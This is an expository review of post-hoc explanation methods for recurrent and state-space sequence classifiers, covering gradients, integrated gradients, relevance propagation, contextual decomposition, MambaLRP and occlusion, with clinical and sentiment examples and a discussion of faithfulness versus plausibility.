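# Explaining Recurrent Sequence Classifiers and Checking the Explanations Against Domain Experts

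## Recurrent classifiers, their explanations, and why no correct explanation is on record

A recurrent classifier is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and assigns it to a class. The sequence may be a patient's vital signs, a run of bank transactions or a student's clicks in an online course. The network keeps information from the steps read so far in a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and its output depends on that vector and on thousands of learned weights. Nobody can tell why the network made a decision by looking at those weights. Researchers have therefore developed post-hoc explanation methods, which are applied after training and estimate which parts of the input the output depended on. They disagree about how to check these estimates, because a dataset records the correct class for each sequence but not the correct explanation.

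In a typical case from intensive care, Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, trained recurrent networks to predict whether a patient would die in the unit, using 48 hours of records covering seven vital signs and sixteen laboratory values. Their best network reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91 on three public databases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of deaths from survivals. For one patient who died, it put the probability of death at 0.86.

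A doctor who saw that number at the bedside would ask what it was based on. The paper uses SHAP, a method that estimates how much each reading shifted the prediction, to answer this. In the last four hours the patient's heart rate had risen while oxygen saturation and blood pressure fell, and several blood values had climbed well before that. This explanation is a reasonable account of a dying patient, but nothing in the database can show whether it is also an accurate account of what the network computed.

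### How a recurrent network carries information forward

At each step $t$ the network combines the new input $x_t$ with the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $g$ is the same at every step. After the last step $T$, an output layer turns $h_T$ into one score per class. The simplest choices of $g$ lose early information quickly, so most of the networks in this field use a gated design, usually the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, give its standard form, here with $\tilde{c}_t$ for the candidate content:

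$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state vector $c_t$ is the network's longer-term memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content enters it, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of it passes into the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Na Pattalung and colleagues found most accurate, works on the same principle with two gates.

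The fifth line is where early inputs become hard to trace. Every step multiplies the old store by a forget gate below 1. By hour 48, whatever entered in hour 1 has passed through 47 such multiplications, and if each gate stood at 0.9, about 0.7% of it would remain along this path. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show what this does to explanations that rest on gradients, that is, on how sensitive the class score $S_c$ is to a small change in an input:

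$$\left|\nabla_{x_t} S_c\right| = \left|\, a \, J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \, b_t \,\right|$$

Here $b_t$ is the effect of the input at step $t$ on the hidden state at that step, each $J_k$ is the derivative of $h_k$ with respect to $h_{k-1}$, and $a$ is the effect of the last hidden state on the score. The product of the $J$ terms has one factor for each step between the input and the end of the sequence. When the factors are small, the measured importance of early steps shrinks towards zero.

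They tested this on artificial sequences of 100 steps, which were pure noise except for one block of values that identified the class. With the block in the middle of the sequence, an LSTM classified 98.6% of cases correctly, so it must have used the block, but the gradient map scored 0.000 for overlap with it. The scale is harsh, since even their own redesigned network, which they count as a success, scored only 0.124. With the block in the first 30 steps, the overlap was again 0.000, but the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time. It had learned next to nothing from the block, so zero overlap may have been correct. A later paper, *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), repeated the design and removed the preference for late steps by changing how the LSTM was trained, so the recurrent equations are not the whole cause.

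In all three intensive-care databases, readings shortly before death had a large effect on the prediction, but the earliest vital signs in the window also had an effect, so the first hours had not vanished from the explanation. The medical importance of a patient's last hours may fully explain their large share, though partial fading of the earlier hours could also have added to it.

### What a local and a global explanation look like

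Post-hoc explanations leave the trained model unchanged, while those built into the model's structure before training are called ante-hoc by Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*. A post-hoc explanation is local if it accounts for one output and global if it describes how the model behaves over a whole class or dataset. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) relate this distinction to what people need. Someone who was refused a loan wants the reasons for that decision, while a scientist or an auditor looking for bias wants the general pattern.

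The usual local explanation is a set of attributions, numbers that give how much each part of the input counted for or against the prediction. For a sequence with $T$ steps and $D$ variables, they form a grid of $T \times D$ cells. In the intensive-care study, the vital signs came hourly and the laboratory values in eight-hour blocks, which makes 432 cells for one patient. A cell is red where the reading raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. The table includes only the changes highlighted in the study for the patient at 0.86.

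| Variable | 40 hours before death | 16 hours before | 4 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | | | rising |
| Oxygen saturation, blood pressure | | | falling |
| Glucose | | rising | |
| Bilirubin, urea nitrogen, clotting time, white cells | rising | | |

Many attribution methods compute scores by comparing the actual input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. For text, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) use word vectors filled with zeros in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. Zeros are harder to use for hospital data, because a heart rate of zero indicates cardiac arrest rather than missing information. An average value or the patient's own earlier reading may work better, but each choice can produce different attributions for the same prediction.

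The simplest global explanation is a ranking of features, which researchers often obtain by averaging local attributions over many patients. Na Pattalung and colleagues ranked platelet count, urea nitrogen and glucose highest among the laboratory values in all three databases, and creatinine, albumin and potassium lowest. In *Interpretable recurrent neural network models for dynamic prediction of the extubation failure*, a study of patients coming off mechanical ventilation, 12 features ranked in the top 20 for all five LSTMs. This shows that the ranking is fairly stable across networks, but not that it is correct. A global explanation can also be a set of rules ("if blood pressure falls for three hours while heart rate rises, predict death") or a state diagram, in which circles represent groups of similar hidden states and arrows represent the inputs that move the network between them.

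Averaging attributions hides differences between patients. Creatinine ranked near the bottom overall, but for a second patient the same method attributed an increase in risk to a large rise in creatinine. Conversely, one patient's grid cannot show whether its pattern is typical. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Beyond Local Inspection*, using convolutional networks that classify electrocardiograms. They could distinguish a systematic tendency of the attribution method from an oddity of one recording only by pooling attributions over many heartbeats.

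### Why a label is not a reason

The labels in the intensive-care study recorded only whether a patient died or survived, not which evidence should lead to that prediction. The network could therefore learn to use any pattern that accompanies death in the data, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a reason.

Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, show that a network can predict diagnoses fairly well from which tests doctors ordered, whereas a doctor diagnoses from the results. Using data from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit, they trained LSTMs to predict 128 diagnoses that physicians had recorded. One LSTM received no measurements, only which variables the staff had measured in each hour, and reached a pooled AUC of 0.841. An LSTM given the measurements instead reached 0.866, and one given both reached 0.873. Predicting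 each diagnosis at its usual frequency gives 0.713, so knowing what staff chose to measure was enough to achieve about four-fifths of the best network's gain over that baseline.

Even without such indicators, a recurrent network can learn to recognise filled-in values, as Lipton and colleagues point out, because a reading carried forward is identical to the previous hour's. Na Pattalung and colleagues filled their gaps in this way and entered −1 for anything never measured. So when their explanation attributes a prediction to creatinine, the network may have used the creatinine level or the timing of the tests.

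Text classifiers show the same gap. Poerner and colleagues describe a collection of newsgroup posts in which the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in an electronics group. An explanation of a convolutional network marked the name as evidence for electronics. The human annotator had correctly left it unmarked, since a surname doesn't make a post about electronics. An expert rationale is the set of input parts that an expert marks as the reasons for a class. It records what justifies the class, while an explanation is supposed to record what influenced the particular network's output, so the two can differ and both be correct.

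### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe this difference with two terms from earlier work, and argue that researchers must keep the two apart. Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who takes such an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending for the model's real reasons.

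They conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People need an explanation only if they do not already understand the model, and in that case they cannot tell whether the explanation is faithful. Human-made reference answers fail for a similar reason, since they encode what the model *should* have used. The argument is strong for a network trained on hospital records, but weaker when researchers have designed the task themselves and know which inputs matter.

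An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

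Applied work still often conflates the two properties. Mahmoud, Abdelmoreed and colleagues (2026) built recurrent and convolutional sepsis classifiers in *Explainable deep learning for early sepsis detection from ICU time-series data*. They write that the attributions for one of the convolutional networks validate the model because a fast breathing rate and abnormal chloride are known signs of the illness, but that match is evidence of plausibility.

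Faithfulness has no agreed measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that it should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a network raises an alarm for low blood pressure or for a fast heart rate, and a patient has both. An explanation that marks only blood pressure passes one common test, because the alarm persists when every other input is removed. It fails another, because the heart rate still triggers the alarm when blood pressure is removed. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle which measure to use, and that the choice has to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

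### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation gives experts the real task. For example, intensive-care doctors would assess patients with and without the explanations, and researchers would compare their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. In forward simulation, for instance, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed score as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after human experiments have validated the kind of model being explained, but they also allow it for immature methods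 and where human experiments would be unethical.

Researchers mostly evaluate explanations with computed scores rather than human studies. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found 128 (0.7%) that included any kind of human study. A keyword search will miss some, but hardly enough to make such studies common. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, attribute the imbalance partly to the cost and time of user studies.

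Sequences of measurements make the human levels harder still. Rojat and colleagues observe that most people can grasp a photograph at a glance but few can do the same with a signal plotted over time, so judging an explanation of such a signal takes expert knowledge. *What Clinicians Want* (2019), a survey of intensive-care and emergency clinicians, found that these experts' ideas of a useful explanation sometimes differed from those in the machine-learning literature.

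### A bad explanation or a bad classifier

Arras and colleagues note that real data typically come with no ground-truth explanation, that is, no known answer to which inputs the model used. An odd-looking explanation may therefore mean that the method misdescribes the classifier, or that it accurately describes a faulty one. Their LSTM misclassified the film-review sentence "it never fails to engage us", and the attributions suggested that it had ignored "never". It had taken the word into account in the shorter phrase "never engages us", so they suspect that the strongly negative "fails" masked the effect of "never" in the full sentence. This interpretation places the fault in the classifier, but its reliability depends on the method that produced the attributions.

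Gumpfer and colleagues applied two variants of one explanation method to the same convolutional network, which detects poor blood supply to the heart. One variant placed 4.6% of its attribution on the segment of the heartbeat that guidelines tell cardiologists to inspect, and the other placed 63.8% there. Because the network was identical, the difference comes from the variants. It is still unclear which variant describes the network better, and the researchers state that they measured plausibility.

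More often, there is no record of what the network used. Na Pattalung and colleagues cite earlier research to support creatinine's low overall ranking, and they present its large contribution for one patient as an insight into that patient. Both interpretations may be right, but without such a record, no result for creatinine could have counted against the explanation.

Researchers have responded to this difficulty in four ways. Some test explanation methods on artificial tasks whose correct explanation is known in advance. Others alter the input or the network and check whether the output, or the explanation, changes as it should. A third group, common in medicine, uses the domain expert as the reference and considers an explanation good if it agrees with what the expert would mark. A fourth judges an explanation by what people can do with it, such as predicting the classifier's output or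 catching its errors.

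## Explaining one prediction by tracing it back through the network

One way to explain a prediction is to start from the class score and work back through the network's calculations to the inputs. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the score changes with each input, while relevance methods divide the score itself among the inputs. Both have difficulty with recurrent networks, because a gate multiplies one signal by another and it is unclear how much of the product to attribute to each.

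### Gradients

The simplest method uses the class score's sensitivity to each input, that is, the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $x_i$. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, used the squared derivative as the attribution:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The method computes the attributions for every input with one forward pass and one backward pass, so it takes little compute even for long sequences. However, squaring removes the sign, so the attributions do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The paper shows this with an LSTM that sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes. The ten words with the highest attributions for "very positive" included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

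A gradient can also miss an input that mattered a lot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so $x$ gets no attribution, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM level off similarly. A reading that has pushed a gate fully open may therefore get almost no attribution through that gate, even though its effect was strong.

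Multiplying the derivative by the input's value restores the sign at the same cost:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives exactly what each input adds to the score. The product is still zero wherever the network's output is flat, and an input whose value is zero gets no attribution however steep the slope. If researchers rescale each vital sign so that its average is zero, an average heart rate gets no attribution, even if it raises the network's predicted chance of survival. Both the gradient alone and the gradient times the input also contain the long product of derivatives that shrinks the attributions to early time steps.

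### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with the flat regions by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example above, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property known as completeness. If a baseline patient had a predicted risk of 0.10, the attributions for the intensive-care patient, whose predicted risk is 0.86, would add up to 0.76.

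A computer approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at many points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, which is practical for one patient but slow for a whole hospital database.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Besides zeros and averages, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a random sample from the training data and a structured reference such as a blurred image, and it argues that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero, such as a black image, but sequences have no such obvious candidate. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) applied the method to LSTMs that classified reviews, and they got reasonable values only after long experimentation and advice from the method's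 inventors. They used a sequence of full stops as the baseline and rescaled each review's scores, but numerical problems still made the output unusable for about 6% of the Yelp reviews.

The straight line is also a choice. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that any other path from baseline to input also satisfies completeness. But other paths can lose symmetry, the guarantee that two inputs with identical roles and identical values get identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the choice of path can change attributions, using a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs move from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3 along a straight line, the first input is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Changing one input at a time and averaging over both orders instead gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan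 and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

For hospital records, the line can also pass through meaningless inputs. If researchers code a test that nobody ordered as −1, the points between −1 and a real creatinine value represent neither a missing test nor a result a patient could have, but the network's slope at those points still counts toward the average.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

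Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the chosen class's score, $S_c(x)$, backward through the network. It sets the relevance of that class's output neuron to $S_c(x)$ and ignores the other classes, then divides this relevance among the neurons layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Each neuron passes on as much relevance as it receives, a principle that *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares to the conservation of electric charge.

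In a linear layer, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the values below it, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. Each lower neuron gets relevance in proportion to what it added to that sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and a value of 0.5, made up of 0.6 from one input and −0.1 from another. Leaving out $\epsilon$, the inputs receive relevances of 1.2 and −0.2, which add up to 1. If the contributions had been 0.51 and −0.50, the inputs would have received 51 and −50. The constant $\epsilon$ limits such large values by keeping the denominator away from zero, but it absorbs some relevance. The bias $b_j$ also absorbs a share, which is not passed to any input. Relevance passes through activation functions unchanged. Apart from these losses, the attributions add up to the class score. The procedure takes one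 forward and one backward pass.

LRP still makes assumptions, even though it has no explicit baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that this rule gives the same result as gradient times input on networks that have no biases and whose only non-linearity sets negative values to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP follows the network's internal steps, so two networks that return the same output for every input can still get different attributions. Training may produce either network by chance. The objection is strong if an explanation should describe how outputs depend on inputs, but weaker if it should be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because two networks can reach the same outputs through different internal steps.

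### Dividing relevance between a gate and its signal

The linear rule works because each term's contribution to a sum is easy to separate from the others. An LSTM gate instead multiplies a signal. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of 0.5, the product is 0.45. Suppose its relevance is also 0.45. Setting either factor to zero would make the product zero, so there is no obvious reason to assign more of the relevance to one than to the other.

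Researchers have tried four rules. Arras and colleagues proposed "signal takes all" in 2017. *RUDDER* (2018), which used LRP to trace delayed rewards in reinforcement learning, is a source of both the proportional rule and the equal split. Arras and colleagues added a version with absolute values when they compared explanation methods for LSTMs. The last column of the table gives the results when the signal is −0.5 instead, which makes the product and its relevance −0.45.

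| Rule | Gate's fraction | Gate and signal, signal = 0.5 | Gate and signal, signal = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | $0$ | 0 and 0.45 | 0 and −0.45 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{z_g}{z_g + z_s}$ | 0.29 and 0.16 | −1.01 and 0.56 |
| Absolute values | $\dfrac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert + \lvert z_s\rvert}$ | 0.29 and 0.16 | −0.29 and −0.16 |
| Equal split | $\tfrac{1}{2}$ | 0.225 and 0.225 | −0.225 and −0.225 |

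All four rules conserve relevance, so that property cannot be used to choose between them. But the proportional rule handles negative signals badly: its denominator shrinks to 0.4, the shares become larger than the relevance being divided, and the signal gets positive relevance even though it lowered the product. A signal near −0.9 would make the shares extremely large. Signals in an LSTM lie between −1 and 1, so this problem arises in normal use. In their 2019 experiments on film reviews, Arras and colleagues needed a stabiliser of 0.2 to keep this rule numerically stable, compared with 0.001 for the others.

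Arras and colleagues argued in 2017 that the gate should receive no relevance because its influence is already counted. The gate controls how much of the signal gets through during the forward pass, and this determines how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. If the gate had been 0.1, the product would have been 0.05 instead of 0.45, so it would have added a ninth as much to the next sum and received a ninth as much relevance to pass down.

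The 2019 paper adds a mathematical argument. It approximates the product's relevance as a constant times $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$, where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are now the values before squashing, and expands this function around the nearest point where it is zero. The sigmoid is never zero, so that point has the same gate and a signal of zero, and the expansion assigns all the relevance to the signal. The result is exact if the signal passes through no squashing function. With tanh it is slightly off. In the worked example, the expansion yields 0.49 when there is 0.45 to distribute.

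The signal-takes-all rule also did much better than the other three rules in deletion tests and on a task of adding numbers. However, it passes no relevance to the gates, so it misses any influence an input has by setting a gate. Suppose a sudden fall in blood pressure affects an LSTM only by closing the forget gate, which erases hours of reassuring readings. The fall receives no relevance through the gate, even though it changed the prediction.

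Arras and colleagues' 2019 paper proposes avoiding the blind spot by changing the network. It describes LSTMs whose gates have no direct connection to the input, so new information can enter only through the signal. It also fixes the forget gate at 1. With an ordinary forget gate, the relevance of an early step contains the product of all later forget gates, so it usually shrinks with distance. Part of this shrinkage is correct, because the stored content has shrunk by the same factor. But an early reading may also have shaped later gates and later content, and the simplified calculation behind the formula omits that influence. The redesigned networks avoid both problems, but researchers must train them from the start, so they can't be used to explain an LSTM that a hospital already has.

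### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues took a different approach to products, designed specifically for LSTMs. Their method, contextual decomposition, starts from a phrase that the user selects and runs the network forward while keeping two accounts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts hold everything that involves other words. After the last step, the output layer multiplies the hidden state by its weights $W$, so $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's contribution to the class scores and $W\gamma_T$ is the rest.

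Separating the phrase's contribution from that of the other terms takes two steps. The first is to split the output of each squashing function, which is difficult because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues add the terms in every possible order and average the change each one makes to the output. For example, if the phrase supplies 1 and the rest −0.5, the output is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$. Adding the phrase first changes the output by 0.76, and adding it second changes it by 0.92, so its share is the average, 0.84. The rest gets −0.38, and the two shares add up to 0.46.

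Once each gate and each signal is a sum of parts, the method can multiply out their product. Take the forget gate at 0.9 and the old cell state at 0.5 again. Let the gate consist of 0.5 from the phrase and 0.4 from the rest, and the cell state of 0.3 from the phrase and 0.2 from the rest. The product of 0.45 then has four terms:

- phrase with phrase: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
- gate from the rest, content from the phrase: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
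- gate from the phrase, content from the rest: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- rest with rest: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

Only the first term goes to $\beta$. The other 0.30, including the two interactions, goes to $\gamma$. The product of a gate's bias and a phrase term counts towards the phrase. Unlike the signal-takes-all rule, the method credits the phrase with its effect through the input and forget gates. It doesn't do this for the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues left whole because splitting it did not improve their results.

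This is why the method can score phrases as well as words. For the phrase "not bad", $\beta$ includes every interaction between the two words, which the sum of their separate scores would leave out. Subtracting the word scores from the phrase score isolates the interaction, and on phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting" these differences clearly separated positive from negative negations. In patient data, a phrase could be six consecutive hours.

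Murdoch and colleagues' main example is "used to be my favorite", a negative phrase containing a positive word. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and two other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then collected film reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's, and measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61 and integrated gradients 0.33. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative.

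That comparison used human labels for the phrases as its reference, so it measured plausibility. Arras and colleagues object that such labels ignore the rest of the sentence, which an LSTM takes into account. The methods may also measure different things. In "used to be my favorite", the word "favorite" may well have lowered the score in combination with "used to be". If so, a method that credits words with their interactions would be right to mark "favorite" negative, even though contextual decomposition, which removes those interactions, would correctly mark it positive.

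Although $\beta$ and $\gamma$ always add up to the true hidden state, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, points out that the split between them only approximates a word's effect on the prediction. Allocating the interactions differently would give a different score. The method also takes more computation than LRP, because every word or phrase requires its own pass through the network. Scoring each step of a sequence of length $T$ takes on the order of $T^2$ steps of computation, against $2T$ for LRP. The equations are also specific to the LSTM's gates, so they do not apply directly to other recurrent designs.

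### State-space models

State-space models are a newer kind of recurrent network, and the best-known design is Mamba. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, give its core as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Unlike an LSTM, Mamba applies no squashing function to its hidden state. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ were fixed, each output would be a weighted sum of the inputs, and gradient times input would recover each input's contribution exactly. But Mamba computes all three from the current input, which lets it keep some inputs and discard others. $A_t$ therefore acts much like a forget gate and $B_t$ like an input gate, and each input affects the output both through its content and through the matrices computed from it.

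Gradient times input fails here because it counts a product twice. If a gate of 0.9 multiplies a signal of 0.5, the product is 0.45. The derivative with respect to the gate is 0.5, and multiplying it by the gate's value gives 0.45. The same calculation for the signal gives another 0.45, so the attributions total 0.90. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three places in Mamba where relevance is not conserved: the selective matrices, a gate on each block's output, and an activation function that multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input.

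MambaLRP applies the signal-takes-all rule to the matrices and the activation function, treating the controlling factor as a constant during the backward pass. For the output gate it uses the equal split. In a deletion test on film reviews, this scored about a quarter higher than giving the gate nothing. The equal split had done badly on LSTMs, probably because an LSTM gate only scales a signal by a value between 0 and 1, whereas Mamba's output gate is a transformed copy of the input with no upper limit and so carries content of its own.

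With these factors treated as constants, gradient times input on the modified network gives the MambaLRP attributions. On a small Mamba model, MambaLRP took 0.43 seconds per explanation without optimised graphics-card code, while integrated gradients with 30 points took 22.8 seconds. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested text and image classifiers, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. None of this work used measurements over time. MambaLRP also shares a limitation with the LSTM rule, because it gives an input no credit for affecting the prediction by changing $A_t$.

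Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, give the selective matrices a share. Their method, designed for image classifiers of the VMamba type, explains the difference between the score for the actual input and the score for a reference input. For a product of a gate $a$ and a signal $b$, with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$ and changes $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the shares are

$$R_a = b^0 \Delta a + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b, \qquad R_b = a^0 \Delta b + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\,\Delta b$$

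Each factor gets the effect of its own change and half of the joint effect. Suppose the reference values were 0.6 for the gate and 0.1 for the signal. The product rose from 0.06 to 0.45, an increase of 0.39, of which the gate gets 0.09 and the signal 0.30. A gate that stayed at its reference value gets nothing.

Two of the older gate rules are special cases of this formula. If both reference values are zero, the gate and the signal get 0.225 each, which is the equal-split rule. If the reference gate is 0.9 and the reference signal is zero, the gate gets 0 and the signal gets 0.45, which is the signal-takes-all rule. So a rule for dividing relevance at a gate implicitly assumes a baseline, which is the value the gate would have had without the information.

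VMamba needs another rule because new content enters its hidden state as a product of three factors: a step size, an input matrix and the feature itself. MambaLIFT gives each factor half of every pairwise effect it takes part in and a third of the three-way effect. Kakati and Puhan also tried assigning each interaction to whichever factor changed last. The attributions still added up exactly, but their rank correlation with the original ones was between 0.83 and 0.85. Changing the reference had a much larger effect. Attributions computed against a black image and against a uniform image of the average colour had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although both sets added up exactly.

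The method is also slow. An explanation averaged over four references took at least 3.2 seconds per image on the smaller of two networks, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, partly because the slower method used higher numerical precision. It beat MambaLRP in a deletion test that replaced pixels with the average colour, but had little or no advantage when the test replaced them with a blurred image.

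Kakati and Puhan also checked whether the shares predict the effect of intervening in the network. With random noise as the reference, the attributions assigned 30% of the score difference to information that the hidden state had carried forward from earlier steps. When they replaced that information with its reference values, the score rose by 29% of the difference instead of falling by 30%. The intervention may have put the network into a state that never occurred in training, which would make its response hard to interpret. But the attributions had summed almost exactly to the score difference, so a completeness check would not have revealed the mismatch.

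## Explaining one prediction by changing the input

Gradient and relevance methods need access to the network's weights. A bank that buys a fraud detector may only be able to send it a sequence and read the score. The bank can still explain that score by changing part of the sequence, running the network again and measuring how much the score changes. Covert and Lundberg (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort these methods by how they remove an input, which output they observe, and how they turn the changes into one number per input. Choosing how to remove an input is the hardest of these choices for sequences, for the same reason that a baseline is hard to choose.

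### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one part of the input with a fixed value and uses the resulting fall in the class score as that part's attribution:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with part $i$ replaced. A part can be a single reading, a whole variable or a window of consecutive steps. *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (Suresh, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) used occlusion to interpret LSTMs that predicted when intensive-care patients would start or stop treatments such as ventilation. *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms* (2017) describes a version that replaces the signal inside a sliding window with a constant, and notes that it is hard to know which constant amounts to deleting the information.

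Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021), in *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, developed occlusion into a procedure called mime. They trained a GRU, among other networks, to estimate arterial blood pressure from an electrocardiogram and an optical pulse signal from the fingertip. Replacing the whole pulse signal with zeros raised the GRU's average error from 17.6 to 20.0, while doing the same to the electrocardiogram raised it to 19.0. By this measure, the GRU relied more on the pulse signal.

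When Resta and colleagues occluded only 25 steps at a time (0.2 seconds), the electrocardiogram had a larger average effect than the pulse signal, 0.62 against 0.52. The two signals tied at 75 steps, and the pulse signal led at 125 steps, with 1.54 against 1.43. These differences are small compared with the reported spread, but they show that a ranking by occlusion can depend on the window length. Occluding even a short stretch of the electrocardiogram could disturb the GRU's output for up to two seconds, because the hidden state carries the change forward.

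The whole-signal test measures a signal's effect on error, which can differ from its influence on the predictions. Zeroing the pulse signal slightly reduced the validation error of a second network, a GRU with convolutional layers, from 14.8 to 14.5. The signal evidently did not help that network on the validation data, but its predictions may still have depended on it.

For classifiers, mime compares the network's loss before and after occlusion and keeps only the windows whose removal changes the predicted class. Resta and colleagues compared its results with integrated gradients on heartbeats labelled healthy or diseased. The two methods chose the same or an adjacent window as most important in 68.2% of signals. However, they used an ordinary feed-forward network. Each heartbeat also had only 187 steps, so two random choices would agree this closely about 34% of the time with 25-step windows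 and 63% with 50-step windows.

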